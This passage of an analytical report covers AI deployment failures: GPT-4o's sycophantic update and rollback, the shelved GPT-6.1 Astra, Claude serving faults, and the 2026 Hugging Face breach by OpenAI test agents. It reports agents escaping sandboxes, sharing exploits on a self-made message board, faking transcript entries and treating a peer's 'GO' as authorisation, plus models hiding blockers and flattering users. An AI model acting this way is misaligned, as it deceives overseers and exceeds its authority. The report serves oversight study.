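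People also rate an answer soon after reading it, when praise for a rash decision feels good, and few will return months later to change a thumbs-up. OpenAI conceded something similar when it wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Measuring return visits has a similar weakness, since people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. According to The Decoder, HH won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

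Yet OpenAI withdrew the update partly because users complained, so they can't all have liked it. Average ratings can rise even when a minority strongly objects. A thumbs-down also gives no reason, whereas a screenshot shows other people exactly what the model wrote, and they may recognise flattery more easily when someone else is receiving it.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o long afterwards. OpenAI planned to retire it in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but after protests it kept the model available to paying subscribers until February 2026. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, which relays that outlet's reporting, adds that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of OpenAI's models. About 0.1% of customers, or roughly 800,000 people, were still using it. Schechner (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, describes one user who cried on learning that it would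 be retired. Users may have valued GPT-4o for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, but if OpenAI had listened only to its most attached users, it would have kept its most sycophantic model.

### The promises and their record

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give testers' judgement more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It said it would now announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had called the earlier post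 "relatively thin", compared the 2 May post to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI's promise to document small updates is the easiest to check, and there is decent evidence that the company has acted on it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* accompanied GPT-5.2 in December 2025 (a system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests). Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update and has sections on deception, mental health and cases that users had flagged. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed nineteen days later for GPT-6.1 Terra. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the everyday chat version of GPT-6.2 refused slightly more legitimate requests in difficult tests, the sort of limitation OpenAI had promised to mention.

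A list of announced updates can't reveal an unannounced one. The promise also covered only the models in ChatGPT, so it would not apply to a change in the GPT-4.1 model that Facchini's audit tested through the API.

Progress on sycophancy is harder to judge. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced it by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, which implies the company now measures it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites some outside support. In a study by academics in London and New York, GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

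The improvement was uneven, since ChatGPT-5 still did badly in the August 2025 tests in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. OpenAI's figure and those tests measure different things, so both may be right, but anyone who relied on OpenAI's figure alone would have expected better results in August.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The promise to block a launch over behaviour faced a public test in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but dropped the plan after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior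 Release* (2026) reports that the company gave the same two reasons.

Most other details come from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September and outlets that retold it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. It was also reportedly more deceptive, as it didn't always describe its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. These accounts give no failure rates or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model did.

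OpenAI did have a relevant test by then. After its models breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If this was one of the two evaluations in question, GPT-6.1 Astra had a demanding baseline.

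The new models in 2025 and 2026 both had improvements that users would welcome. GPT-6.1 Astra showed less "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This time OpenAI didn't let the improvement outweigh the warning, as it had promised in 2025.

Even so, the shelving is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2026 warning included test results, whereas in the harder 2025 case OpenAI had to weigh testers' unease against good numbers. A summer of security incidents had also given OpenAI a reason to hold back an agent that exceeded its authority, regardless of the company's promises about personality.

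OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and makes the company's release standard harder to identify. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which appears to concern the same fault. OpenAI had given poor reporting to users as one of its two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it released the successor with a known regression in that area. The regression may have been small enough to accept, but without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model met OpenAI's standard or was released despite falling short of it.

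### Rollback as a safeguard

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. A company that accepts this might focus on noticing faults quickly and reversing them. This is reasonable up to a point, because people use ChatGPT for more purposes than any test suite could list, and a company that tried to test them all would never release anything.

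Tests can also be falsely reassuring if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being evaluated. According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The April 2025 rollback worked. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, controlled the service centrally, and changed the system prompt on the same day it recognised the problem.

The limits of testing excuse a company for missing a fault that nobody had thought of, but OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy. The company had a rule against it, staff had discussed it, and testers had sensed that something was wrong. A few dozen prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs would probably have exposed the change, which the public noticed within days.

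The April flattery was also unusually easy to notice. A milder shift might have lasted much longer, and if Altman was right to blame "the last couple of" updates, an earlier shift did. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had problems with sycophancy. A rollback only restores the previous version, so it does little to fix a fault that has built up over several updates.

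It also doesn't help people who have already acted on an answer. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the rollout took about two days. It is unknown how many of them the update harmed. Digital Trends reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026, but that count doesn't separate the April version from the others. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse.

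Reversing an update would be more useful if the rollout were slower, since fewer people would encounter a fault before someone found it. OpenAI released the chat version of GPT-6.2 to paying and business users first, according to Geekweek, whereas GPT-6 had gone to all 1.2 billion users in October. Geekweek doesn't give safety as the reason.

Release tests matter more for agents than for chatbots. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but if an agent exceeds its authority and deletes a file, restoring the old model won't bring the file back. Rollback also depends on knowing which change to reverse. OpenAI had one recent update to suspect, but when the fault lies in the serving infrastructure, as it did when Anthropic's Claude gave degraded answers, there may be no new model to withdraw.

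## Claude's degraded answers and the limits of reading user data

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the complaints to three faults in the servers and software that run the models. The weights had not changed, so this was what Facchini calls version drift.

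Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Its rule is that users should get answers of the same quality whichever chip Claude runs on. The three faults broke that rule in different ways.

| Fault | Began | Models | Published share | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Main repair on 4 September |
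| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | None | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Faulty search for the likeliest tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share of requests affected peaked two days later. The fault was rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September.

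A small share of misrouted requests can still affect many people. If each request independently has a probability $p$ of being misrouted, the chance that someone who sends $n$ requests is affected at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of being affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

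The other two faults came from separate deployments in late August, while the first was still active. Sonnet 4 may have had all three at once, so repairing one wouldn't have stopped the complaints about the model.

### How the same weights give different answers

A model's weights produce a score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$, and other software turns the scores into a choice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for the probability of each token:

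$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often Claude chooses less likely tokens. Claude's servers typically keep only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%, and draw one of them at random.

Suppose Claude is drafting a contract and has written "payment is due within 30". The next word is "days" with a probability of 90%, "working" with 5%, "calendar" with 3% and "minutes" with 2%. If a fault in the software, rather than in the model's weights, discards the most likely word, the probabilities of the other three rise to 50%, 30% and 20%. The contract may now say "30 working days", which reads naturally but gives the customer about two extra weeks to pay.

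Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that its servers sometimes dropped the most likely token on Google's TPU chips at temperature zero, when the model should always choose that token. Claude is too large for one chip, so tokens have to be ranked consistently across several. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and the difference in rounding could make the rankings inconsistent. Engineers added a workaround.

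In August 2025 Anthropic corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. For some models and some numbers of requests processed together, the search returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could also change the outcome.

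The corrupted output came from a separate misconfiguration, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer. The routing fault degraded answers by sending short requests to servers configured for long contexts. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers answered short requests worse.

### Why detection took weeks

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, so the routing fault went undetected for at least about three weeks. The company says it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. That is understandable because, as Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, such complaints are often unfounded.

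Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried the change on a small group first. Its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, which matters because a fault that affects a share $p$ of requests and lowers the success rate on them by $d$ reduces the overall score by only $pd$.

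If Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and a degraded request succeeds 20 percentage points less often, degrading 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.16 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 1.3 points, and reducing that error to half the size of the fall takes around 250,000 questions. At the peak of 16%, the score falls by 3.2 points and about 625 questions are enough. The 20 points are invented, but they suggest that an ordinary benchmark had little chance of catching the fault early on and a decent chance at the end of August. The questions would have had to go through the live service, because scores on a correctly configured test server would not have fallen.

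Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. When reports spiked on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change it had made that day.

Anthropic's engineers also couldn't freely look at the bad answers, because the company's privacy and security controls limit when they may read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. To judge whether an answer is worse than it should be, an engineer usually needs to see the question, which may contain a diagnosis, a client's contract or unpublished code. Getting the missing evidence can therefore mean reading the personal data of someone who never agreed to help with debugging.

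It is unclear how much the limits on reading user data slowed the investigation. To find the routing fault, engineers mainly needed the length of each request and the type of server that handled it. Anthropic later published the share of requests misrouted in a single hour, so it apparently had these records. Conversation text would have helped more with the fault in the token search, though even the exact prompt might not have reproduced it.

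### Finding faults without reading every conversation

Users can share a conversation with the thumbs-down button in Claude's apps or a command in Claude Code. Engineers can then read the full text with the user's permission, and Anthropic says that detailed reports helped it isolate the faults. But people report only the errors they notice, and a user who easily spots a Thai word in an English answer may miss a wrong payment term in a contract until somebody pays late. The user also can't consent on behalf of a patient or colleague mentioned in the conversation.

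Software could instead scan all conversations and show engineers only totals, such as how many English conversations per hour contained Thai characters on each type of server. That count would probably have exposed the corrupted output within a day or two. Counting thumbs-down clicks by server type might have exposed the routing fault too. But totals cover only what somebody thought to count, and engineers can't use them to work out how a particular answer went wrong. A breakdown by server, hour and language may also leave a single customer in a group, and the software then has to withhold that group's figure, even if the fault is there.

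A provider can test its production system continuously without using personal data, because it writes the prompts and knows the right answers. These tests can catch faults that arise only in live traffic. With sticky routing, however, a test program that stays in one session may keep reaching the same healthy server, so the tests have to start new sessions from many places. Even then, a fault that occurs only with an unusual combination of prompt and server load may never appear.

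Investigating a fault like that may require real conversations. A provider could keep them for a short time, let a few named engineers open them for a stated investigation, and log every access. Stored conversations are of little use unless they are kept for longer than a fault takes to detect. A 14-day store opened on 29 August would have reached back only to 15 August, ten days after the routing fault began. Longer storage puts more private text at risk in a breach, though the law may require it for some logs. It seems sensible to start with production tests and routing records, and to open stored conversations only when these show a fault but not its cause.

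Anthropic's changes mostly went in this direction. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, and announced no wider access to conversations. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the approximate token search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

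### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

By early March 2026, Anthropic was investigating new complaints, this time about Claude Code. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, again found three overlapping causes, all in the harness around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It explained this inside the program, and reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it shipped a change to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to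 keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Several weaknesses from 2025 recurred. Anthropic again struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the reasoning bug, partly because two unrelated changes obscured it. The word limit had gone through weeks of internal testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the program and which features they used, much as they had depended on the platform in 2025.

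In a sign of progress, Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected. Continuous production tests should make that possible, although the April report doesn't mention them. Tests that called the model directly would have been little help in finding the faults, which were in Claude Code. Finding the causes took weeks, even though the April report doesn't list privacy controls among the obstacles. This is some reason to think that insensitive evaluations, more than privacy controls, caused the delay in 2025 as well.

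Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, to have more staff use the public version, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

Faults are much easier to find when requests fail outright, because software can count failed requests automatically, whereas a poor answer looks like any other completed request. In January 2026, mismatched server settings again made Anthropic's systems distribute traffic badly, but this time some servers became overloaded and users got errors. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the disruption at about two hours across two incidents. The wording of status pages can hide the difference between errors and poor answers. For instance, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) is about elevated errors, not worse answers.

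### What a business customer could have seen

A business that builds a product on Claude is responsible to its users for the results, but in 2025 it couldn't fix any of these faults. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) dates the first notice to businesses, about Opus 4.1, to 29 August, the day after that model's degradation ended. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced the routing fault only on 9 September, 35 days after it began. That notice listed models and dates but gave no way to tell which requests had gone to the wrong servers. A firm that had drafted contracts with Sonnet 4 would have had to recheck a month of work or accept the risk of errors.

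A fixed model version wouldn't have protected the firm. According to Willison, Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, and nothing in the 2025 faults contradicts this. A fixed version prevents the provider from substituting another model under the same name, but the servers, the software that chooses tokens and the harness can still change. In 2026, a business that called the API from its own harness would have avoided all three problems. A Claude Code user could have avoided the first by setting the amount of reasoning explicitly.

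The software and hardware behind a dated model name can change constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, made 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using the same prompt each time. They recorded the label that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration behind it. The most stable dated version returned 37 different labels, and the most common one covered less than a fifth of responses. The label can change without any change in the answers, but a customer can't use the dated name as proof that the configuration it tested is still running.

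Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers run models in protected hardware that signs each response with a code tied to the exact configuration. These signatures could have shown a customer that some Sonnet 4 answers came from differently configured servers, though not that those answers were worse. The method needs the provider's cooperation. At commercial scale it also needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering work and a system for managing the signing keys, which doesn't yet exist for AI services.

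Customers can also monitor a model's behaviour from outside. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, because requests processed together affect each other and successive requests may go to different chips, so the researchers compared averages from consecutive 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. Monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

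The ten providers tracked did not include Anthropic, and only 23% of the services reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for log probabilities by finding prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model visibly alters how often each one appears.

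Hourly monitoring would probably still have missed the routing fault in early August. The fault affected 0.8% of requests, so one test an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days, and a daily average would hide the bad result. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that don't fit the claimed model, in order to catch providers that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper one. It might also detect misrouted requests, but its evaluation covered substituted models, not faulty servers.

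A business has an advantage over Anthropic because it can usually read its own logs. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes how Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, used over 6,800 Claude Code sessions to document the decline in 2026. Incidents in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning, whereas Anthropic's report names other causes. The logs were good evidence that something had changed, but they were less reliable for identifying what.

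LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening, rather than weeks later in a detailed explanation. An early notice may be a false alarm, because many complaints about quality are unfounded. But Anthropic could have told customers in late August 2025 that it was investigating Sonnet 4 and didn't yet know the cause. A firm using the model for contracts could then have had a person check each draft until the investigation ended.

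## OpenAI's agents and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were for internal research and evaluation, and they ran without several of the safeguards that customers' agents have. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often a released agent would do the same, but it is better evidence of how an organisation can receive a warning and not act on it. More than six weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules. A company with agents in production relies on the same steps to get from noticing a problem to stopping it.

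The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not permitted to use the internet or contact other agents. They could install software from an internal package service, which many of them shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group.

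### From the first message to the breach

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the package service | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
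| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders investigated and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Got past the network isolation again and started a new message board | Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
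| 11–13 July | Breached Hugging Face | Nothing recorded |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked the agents to the breach on 20 July |

The messages began after OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks they couldn't complete, for example because a file was missing. On 12 May one of these agents left a note asking whether any other agent had the file. Others found the note and left their own, and the package service gradually became a message board. Information from the board later helped agents get past the network isolation.

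In the breach, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the breach almost by chance. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

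That was nine days after the breach began. How long the earlier rule-breaking went undetected depends on what counts as detection. One team noticed the disallowed internet access at about the time it happened, but the people who could have changed how OpenAI ran its evaluations apparently didn't understand its significance until the investigation of 19 July, almost eight weeks later.

### Rules the agents knew they were breaking

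OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, whereas a newer model often kept trying. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind the breach to be persistent. The company later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the environment had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned rewards, which reinforced them. The models' behaviour had changed, but the sandbox was still based on an older understanding of the threat.

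Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, which gave persistent agents a reason to look for a way out. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This constraint gap differs from the one Yue described with her email agent. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined anyway, because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

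OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no human had given any. Some agents refused to take part.

A broader instruction might have helped, though repeating the task's rule would have done little for agents that already knew it. In experiments after the incident, giving agents ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how much misbehaviour remained. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board. If the same reduction applied to them, about a dozen would still have used it,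 and a single agent was enough to start it.

### A credential that many agents shared

OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for the package service. A log entry made with that credential shows that some agent used the service, but not which one. Because of this evidence gap, responders may know only which evaluation a rule-breaking agent belonged to, and then they have to stop the whole evaluation instead of ending one session. On 27 June the responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation. It is unclear whether they could have identified the individual agents.

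After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. The agents' next message board needed no login, so investigators had to work out which agent had written each message from the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI doing this. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. By matching the transcripts to the board, they found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board had taken part in the attack. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors, and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

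Attribution was possible afterwards, but it took about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. They made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues didn't notice for some time. The researchers saw no case of an analysis agent lying to them, but weren't confident they would have caught one.

The transcripts also had faults. They gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, and many were missing small pieces. Around 7% contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. The false entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

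OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That fits the outside finding if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, but the company doesn't say whether they are. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have solved this problem, because it reveals changes to earlier entries and these entries were false from the start. The record of a command has to come from a system the agent can't reach.

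Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but couldn't rule it out. The copy dates from 20 July, by which time agents had administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

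### An alert with no duty to stop

The responders on 27 June had found the message board and knew which evaluation was involved, yet they advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders may have taken the suspicious network activity for a normal part of the test, although the agents were supposed to attack the test programs and not OpenAI's package service.

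No rule seems to have required the responders to stop the run. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests the existing rules were unclear. This is an accountability gap even though OpenAI had monitoring, on-call staff and the technical means to end an evaluation.

The outage a week later got a much firmer response. The failure of a shared service stops other people working, so somebody has to repair it, whereas an agent can break a rule for weeks without inconveniencing anyone. Responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs of a serious compromise. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board.

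OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders responsible for this response. Yet an internal team had seen board activity in May, and on-call staff had identified the board in June. The leaders dealt with the compromised package service, but OpenAI does not report that they asked why the models kept looking for a way out. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

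A mandatory stop on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the breach. The research model had trained while agents had the message board and internet access, and rebuilding the service didn't change what the model had learned. The decision to restart may have mattered more than the decision not to stop. Before the evaluations resumed, somebody should have had to show that the agents would stay inside the sandbox, or that a monitor would catch them if they didn't.

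OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have" done so.

### What the two reports leave open

The outside investigation can't establish who should have acted. Its agreed scope was the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so the account of the 27 June decision comes only from OpenAI.

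OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. The researchers admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgement calls in the editing, but they stand by their findings.

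The two reports emphasise different motives for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could produce the expected answers within hours of starting the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. OpenAI's blog post acknowledges this too. A monitor that looked only for stolen answers could therefore have missed much of what the agents were doing.

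Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues' description of the instructions partly makes up for this. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning by the models and none by OpenAI's employees. The missing employee reasoning is the more serious omission for anyone trying to understand the response, because without it outsiders can't tell why the June run continued or what became of the observation in May.

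Jackson and Ford (2026) call the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Public authorities may find out more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. This is less certain in Europe because the rules there may not cover the internal model, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

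The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, relaying the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had cited how he communicated with METR, one of its outside investigators. He considered that communication part of his job. OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on confidential information and denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Too little is public to judge who is right. Either way, employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an outside investigator.

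### Where OpenAI was already watching

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents earlier. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text and flag signs of cheating or attempts to get around a restriction. Before the incident, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring on many of its large training runs and on a significant majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach.

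The July post on long-horizon models describes a case in which monitoring led to a pause. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, they told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox, and published the results.

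After this and other failures, OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, and trained the model to retain them better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to decide whether to continue.

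OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity, though it published no counts. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

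The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its other agents to the Hugging Face breach. It isn't clear whether the two models are related. OpenAI probably handled them differently partly because of their scale and how closely they were watched. The long-running model had a limited group of users, whose sessions were monitored, while ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents and no person or machine routinely read their reasoning.

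### Faster alerts and less readable reasoning

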